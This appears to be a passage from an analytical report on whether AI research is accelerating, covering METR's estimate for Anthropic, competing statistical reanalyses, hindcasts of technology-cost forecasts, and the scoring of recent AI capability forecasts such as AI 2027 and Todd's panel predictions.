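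The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR estimated that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. On a logarithmic scale, that range is about one and a half times as wide as the confidence interval, so the choice of method mattered more than the uncertainty METR calculated within its main method.

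The ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 may be too low for Anthropic.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in training compute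 did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025.

Forecasters who work on the AI Futures model reacted within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all moved their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

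Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers for the pace of overall progress to double. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so better algorithms must account for the whole increase. If algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast. Cotra's simple model gives equal weight to researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, so labour must increase by a factor of nine, the square of three. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, algorithms must improve 1.8 times as fast, and labour must increase by a factor of about three. A modest disagreement about the slope therefore implies a large disagreement about how far AI has automated research.

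### One speed-up at each company

A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread, argues instead that the industry-wide break of 2024 was mostly a speed-up at OpenAI, which then set most of the records. Anthropic showed no such break in 2024 but had one in late 2025. Each company's growth rate roughly doubled once and was fairly steady before and after. On this view, Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

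The cause of a speed-up matters for the forecast because a new training method could double a company's rate of progress once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could make progress keep accelerating. nostalgebraist points out that hardly anyone attributed the 2024 break to AI helping with research, because AI agents were not good enough then. A similar break in 2025 therefore needn't have a new cause.

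Splitting the data by company makes a false break more likely because each series is tested separately. If a test that searches for the break date has a false-positive rate of 20%, the probability of at least one false break in three independent series is about half. As a rough check, the next table uses Epoch AI's public scores to compare average growth before and after different models, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5 for Anthropic and from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro for OpenAI.

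| Company | Dividing model | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 12.5 | 21.4 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 13.5 | 23.2 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 12.8 | 21.1 | 1.6 |
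| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's ratio is the same at all three dates, while OpenAI's is high only if the data are split at the unusually weak GPT-5 Pro. This supports the claim that the late-2025 change was mainly at Anthropic. But Anthropic's growth had slowed before then, from an average of 15.5 points a year up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 8.6 points a year over the next seven months, so part of the later speed-up may have been a recovery.

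Anthropic's ratio also depends on where the series ends. Claude Fable 5 scored 4.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier. Ending with Opus 4.8 and dividing at Sonnet 4.5 gives a ratio of 1.3. Ending with Claude Fable 5.2 gives 1.9, although its score comes from Epoch AI's newer method. For a random walk with yearly shocks of 3 points, that change in growth is about 3.1 standard deviations, close to the threshold of 3 for a break date chosen by searching the data. With shocks of 4.6 points, it is 2.0 standard deviations.

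### A jump or a steeper slope

Anthropic's Mythos models are larger and more capable than its Opus models, so their arrival could have caused a permanent jump without changing how fast later models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

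dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several alternative lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the points quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research, gave 1.69. These fits still include an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's 1.9, because the jump explains part of the rise.

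A third version left out Mythos and followed the smaller models, which had recently improved by 34.8 points a year. That rate can't continue for long, since the smaller models would soon overtake Mythos, whose line rises by 27 to 29 points a year. dprkay suggests that the smaller models are partly catching up, because Anthropic may be training them on the larger models' outputs. All these lines were drawn when the same few points were already known, so a good fit does not show which one is right.

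The internal models may also add little independent information. Two of them share dates with public models and score within 1.7 points of them, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, their errors are probably correlated, and treating them as separate observations would make the new slope look more certain than it is. dprkay also lists hiring, higher spending on AI use per researcher and noise as possible explanations. One Anthropic researcher quoted by METR, dprkay notes, favoured a redacted factor other than AI.

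A similar argument followed another METR report, published on 24 November 2026, about a sudden improvement in pretraining at OpenAI. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the improvement matched publicly known events. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. gw considers this explanation the null hypothesis, and thinks anyone claiming a lasting acceleration should have to show evidence against it.

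Later growth rates would help to separate these explanations. If Anthropic adopted a better training method once, growth should settle at the new rate, but if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, growth should keep rising. dprkay suspects that the speed-up was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. Anthropic's earlier growth on the public ECI was about 13 points a year, so going from 1.5 to 2 times would add 6.5 points a year. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 3 points, the growth rates of two successive six-month periods differ by chance with a standard deviation of 6 points a year, so a year of scores would not be enough to detect the change reliably.

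## How trend forecasts fared against later outcomes

A hindcast is a forecast that uses only data up to some past date, so that an analyst can compare it with what happened next. AI series are too short to allow many hindcasts, and the most extensive evidence comes from older technologies.

### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 values, too few for unit-root tests to work well, so they judged the random walk with drift by its forecasts instead.

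Each forecast used six years of data. The average of the five yearly changes in log cost gave the drift, which they added to the latest cost for every year ahead. Repeating this from every possible starting year, for up to 20 years ahead, produced 6,391 forecasts. To pool the technologies, they divided each forecast error by the typical size of that technology's yearly shocks, estimated from the same five changes. If shocks are independent, the average squared error h years ahead should then be

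(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (h + h²/m)

where m is the number of changes used. The second part is the random-walk formula applied earlier to the ECI. The first part equals 2 when m is 5, because five changes sometimes make a technology look much steadier than it is, and its later errors are then huge by comparison.

The actual errors grew with time at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to positive correlation between neighbouring changes. They modelled each year's change as

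change = drift + v(t) + θ·v(t − 1)

where v is a new shock each year and θ is the share of it that repeats the year after. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones closely from three to 20 years ahead, and were slightly too small for the first two years.

This value of θ implies a correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring changes, from θ/(1 + θ²). The long-run variance is 1.9 times the ordinary variance, from (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which accounts for the factor of two. Forecast intervals for distant years therefore need to be about 1.4 times as wide as those from a random walk with independent shocks.

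The value of θ is less certain. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the forecast errors, while a weighted average of the estimates from individual series was only 0.25. A test on the whole distribution of forecast errors rejected 0.25 but not 0.63. Part of the correlation may arise because many of the costs are yearly averages. Working's formula gives a correlation of up to 0.25 between successive changes in averages of a random walk, which corresponds to a θ of 0.27. Averaging could therefore explain a θ of 0.25 but not one of 0.63.

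The random walk also forecast better on average than a fitted trend line, especially over short periods, which suggests that many shocks to technology are permanent. However, the fitted line did better on the ECI records up to June 2026.

Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies involved some hindsight. They dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the full period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. Even for the remaining technologies, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress.

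### Why thousands of forecasts can amount to a few tests

Consider two ten-year forecasts, one made in 2000 and the other in 2001. They share nine of their ten yearly shocks, so if one turns out too low, the other probably will too. With a known drift and independent shocks, the errors of h-year forecasts made k years apart have a correlation of

1 − k/h

when k is less than h. That is 0.9 for these two forecasts, and it reaches zero only when the starting dates are ten years apart. A 30-year record contains 21 overlapping ten-year forecasts but only three separate ones. Estimating the drift from overlapping data adds further correlation.

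Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 forecasts overlap in this way. A technology with 20 years of costs contributes 105 forecasts, all of which depend on the same 14 yearly changes after the first six years. Longer series also contribute more forecasts. Under Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, the price of American milk, with 79 years of data, contributes 1,270, about a fifth of the total. Only nine technologies have enough data for a forecast 20 years ahead.

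To allow for the overlap, the researchers simulated a complete set of series with a known θ, ran the same forecasts on it and recorded the average squared error. They repeated this many times to see how much the error varied by chance. Simulations with independent shocks did not produce errors as large as the real ones. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much.

The procedure simulates each technology separately, so it doesn't account for shocks that affect many technologies at once. Thirty-nine of the 53 technologies are in the chemical category, and most of their data come from one book published in 1972. A change in energy prices could have shifted the costs of many of these technologies together, which would leave even fewer independent tests.

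### Cumulative production and the world economy

Under Wright's law, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this law with a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law did only slightly better. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size.

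This is unsurprising given how running totals behave. If costs fall 20% each time cumulative production doubles, and it doubles every two years, both laws predict a 20% fall every two years. Their predictions diverge only when production growth changes, and a running total smooths out such changes. Installed AI computing power has the same limitation as a predictor of capabilities. As long as it grows steadily, it adds little information beyond the date, and once its growth changes, a forecaster also has to predict chip sales.

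Persistent shocks also matter for much longer forecasts. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) studied the growth of human society over many millennia. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) models world output since at least 10,000 BCE as a diffusion, the continuous-time counterpart of a random walk. Each step starts from the economy's current size, so a plague that halves output also lowers the starting point for later growth. The expected growth rate depends on the economy's size and can rise as the economy gets larger.

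Most of the observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distributions predicted by Roodman's model. Only a fifth would fall there if the model were well calibrated, so its ranges were too wide for most periods, whereas forecast ranges are usually too narrow. But Roodman estimated the model from these same observations, so this comparison isn't a hindcast. The figures for ancient output are also rough reconstructions, and actual output may have fluctuated more than they do.

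Roodman's fitted model implies that output will almost certainly grow without limit in a finite time, with 2047 as the median date. He contrasts this with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, and takes the conflict as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than standard theory suggests. The way the model handles shocks makes its error bars more credible, but the date still depends on extending a curve far beyond the data.

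### Two hindcasts of AI capability scores

Ho and colleagues started their hindcast in September 2024 because reasoning models were just arriving, a choice they call "in some sense maximally pessimistic". Every later record-setter in their data was a reasoning model. Even so, the forecast was only slightly too low. That is encouraging, but it is a single forecast, and they don't score it against a prediction interval. For October 2028, they expect a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

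The 13 record-setting reasoning models on the ECI allow a second check. A line through the first six, ending with GPT-5 in August 2025, rises by 14.0 points a year. Extended to June 2026, it misses the next seven records by between 2.3 points too high and 1.5 points too low. All seven fall inside its naive 95% prediction interval. (These are the scores as Epoch AI calculated them in September 2026, which a forecaster in 2025 would not have had.)

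Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The six-model line gives 167.9 for that date, with an interval of 160.2 to 175.6, which includes the score. The 13-model line gives almost the same forecast, but the score is above its interval. The seven extra records cut the interval's width from 15 points to 6 because the naive formula counts them as independent evidence for the trend, even though they all came from one ten-month period without a large shock.

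### METR's seven-month doubling

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes. They reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, but that the doubling time might have fallen to about four months in 2024. The table projects both rates forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and compares the results with METR's later estimates.

| Model | Forecast with 7-month doubling | Forecast with 4-month doubling | METR's estimate |
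|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | about 12 hours |

The forecast based on a seven-month doubling time was too low every time, and the gap grew. Even at the fast end of the published interval, one doubling every 171 days, the forecast horizon for Opus 4.6 would have been only 3.4 hours. That interval was for the average growth rate, so nobody should have expected it to contain the horizons of individual models. The trend based on a four-month doubling time was much more accurate, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported it at the time.

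Measurement error complicates the comparison. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 starts at 1.8 hours and so includes the seven-month forecast. The interval for Opus 4.6, which starts at 5.3 hours, excludes the seven-month forecast but includes the four-month one. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein had called the measurement "extremely noisy", and it concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

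Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, which suggests how wide a forecast interval should have been. A technology improving as fast as the seven-month trend would have typical yearly shocks of 0.8 to 1.3 doublings, depending on which of their two fitted curves is used. The upper limit of a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 would then have been between 8 and 17 hours, so the model's estimated horizon of 12 hours would have been near that limit. This comparison is rough because the seven-month trend is faster than the improvement of any technology in their data, and a time horizon isn't a cost.

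In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she had raised her forecast above that in case progress had sped up. By March, she thought the forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours.

Her interval may be impossible to score properly. In May 2026 METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours to its list of horizons, which had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR has since added longer tasks, but a horizon measured on the new set isn't strictly comparable with a forecast about the old one. Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

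### AI 2027's accelerating curve

The superexponential curve on the *AI 2027* chart put the 80% time horizon for coding at 4 hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for the previous best. A commenter under tdo's post called this strong evidence against the superexponential model, and another noted that scores on SWE-bench Verified were also well behind the scenario.

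ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reached a milder conclusion. He had thought that 8-hour horizons at 50% success might arrive by then if companies' larger training runs went well. He estimated that horizons had instead doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

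The sceptics were right about the curve on the chart, since the 80% horizon did not reach 3 hours until April 2026. But GPT-5 turned out to be weak evidence against acceleration in general. The horizon rose from 25 minutes in August to 3 hours in April, which is 2.8 doublings in about eight months, or one every three months. METR changed its tasks in between, which may account for some of the increase.

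The chart also contained an error. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that the 80% horizon was advancing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the chart, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasting model itself, at the speed the scenario assumed. Whether the forecast was a clear miss or nearly perfect therefore depends on which curve is treated as the forecast. They grade the pace of progress and do not check whether outcomes fell inside an interval.

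Across all the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025, progress was estimated at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and a preliminary update in July 2026 also gave about 75%. Some predictions were too high and others too low. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

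By November 2026, commentators disagreed about whether the scenario was too fast or too slow. Mowshowitz thought the roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario's curve with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the curve's horizon was 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were also too long, by factors of 33 and 41.

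METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while much of the work inside companies is messier. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Naam's comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the curve predicted METR's measure correctly, but better evidence against using that measure to predict when AI will be able to do whole research jobs.

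### Eighteen months of expert forecasts

The broadest scoring of recent AI forecasts is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also graded his own forecasts, most of which he made for a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

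| Question | Todd's central forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% by the end of 2025 |
| Leading AI companies' annualised revenue | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic |

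Todd counts three outcomes inside his intervals and two outside, both well above his forecasts. Some of the three results inside the intervals are provisional because the year hasn't ended, and he thinks his revenue forecast may prove too high. Five forecasts are too few to judge his calibration. If each interval had an 80% chance of containing the outcome and the results were independent, he would still miss two or more about a quarter of the time.

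He explained the misses by saying that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose a forecaster thinks the time horizon could double every seven months or every four. After two years it would be 11 times as long in the first case and 64 times as long in the second. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 26 times, and a narrow interval around it would exclude both outcomes. To reflect the forecaster's uncertainty, the interval has to be wide enough to include both.

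Todd also says he misjudged the shape of progress on benchmarks. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2% to 4% reflects about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecast that adds the same number of percentage points each year will be much too low on the steep part of the curve. Wider error bars might have happened to include the actual scores, but they would not have corrected the assumed shape.

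Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

### Which way the errors ran

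Most of these AI forecasts were too low, but they provide few independent tests. The seven-month extrapolation, Cotra's range and several of Todd's forecasts all depended on whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would continue. That growth continued, so they were all too low. Including more forecasters or benchmarks from the same 18 months would add more misses but little evidence about the next 18 months.

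Autocorrelation makes naive intervals too narrow on both sides, so these misses do not show that the next error will also be an underestimate. Forecasters in the survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite overestimated the 2025 SWE-bench Verified score, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the actual score was 81%.

A fast period may carry over into the next one. Farmer and Lafond's model implies a correlation of 0.45 between growth in successive years, so a year with one more doubling than usual would be followed, on average, by a year with 0.45 more doublings than usual. After that, growth in the model returns to its average rate, starting from the higher level. If the average rate has risen, as several analyses of AI since 2024 suggest, growth would stay faster. Telling these cases apart requires outcomes from later periods that do not overlap with the ones already scored.
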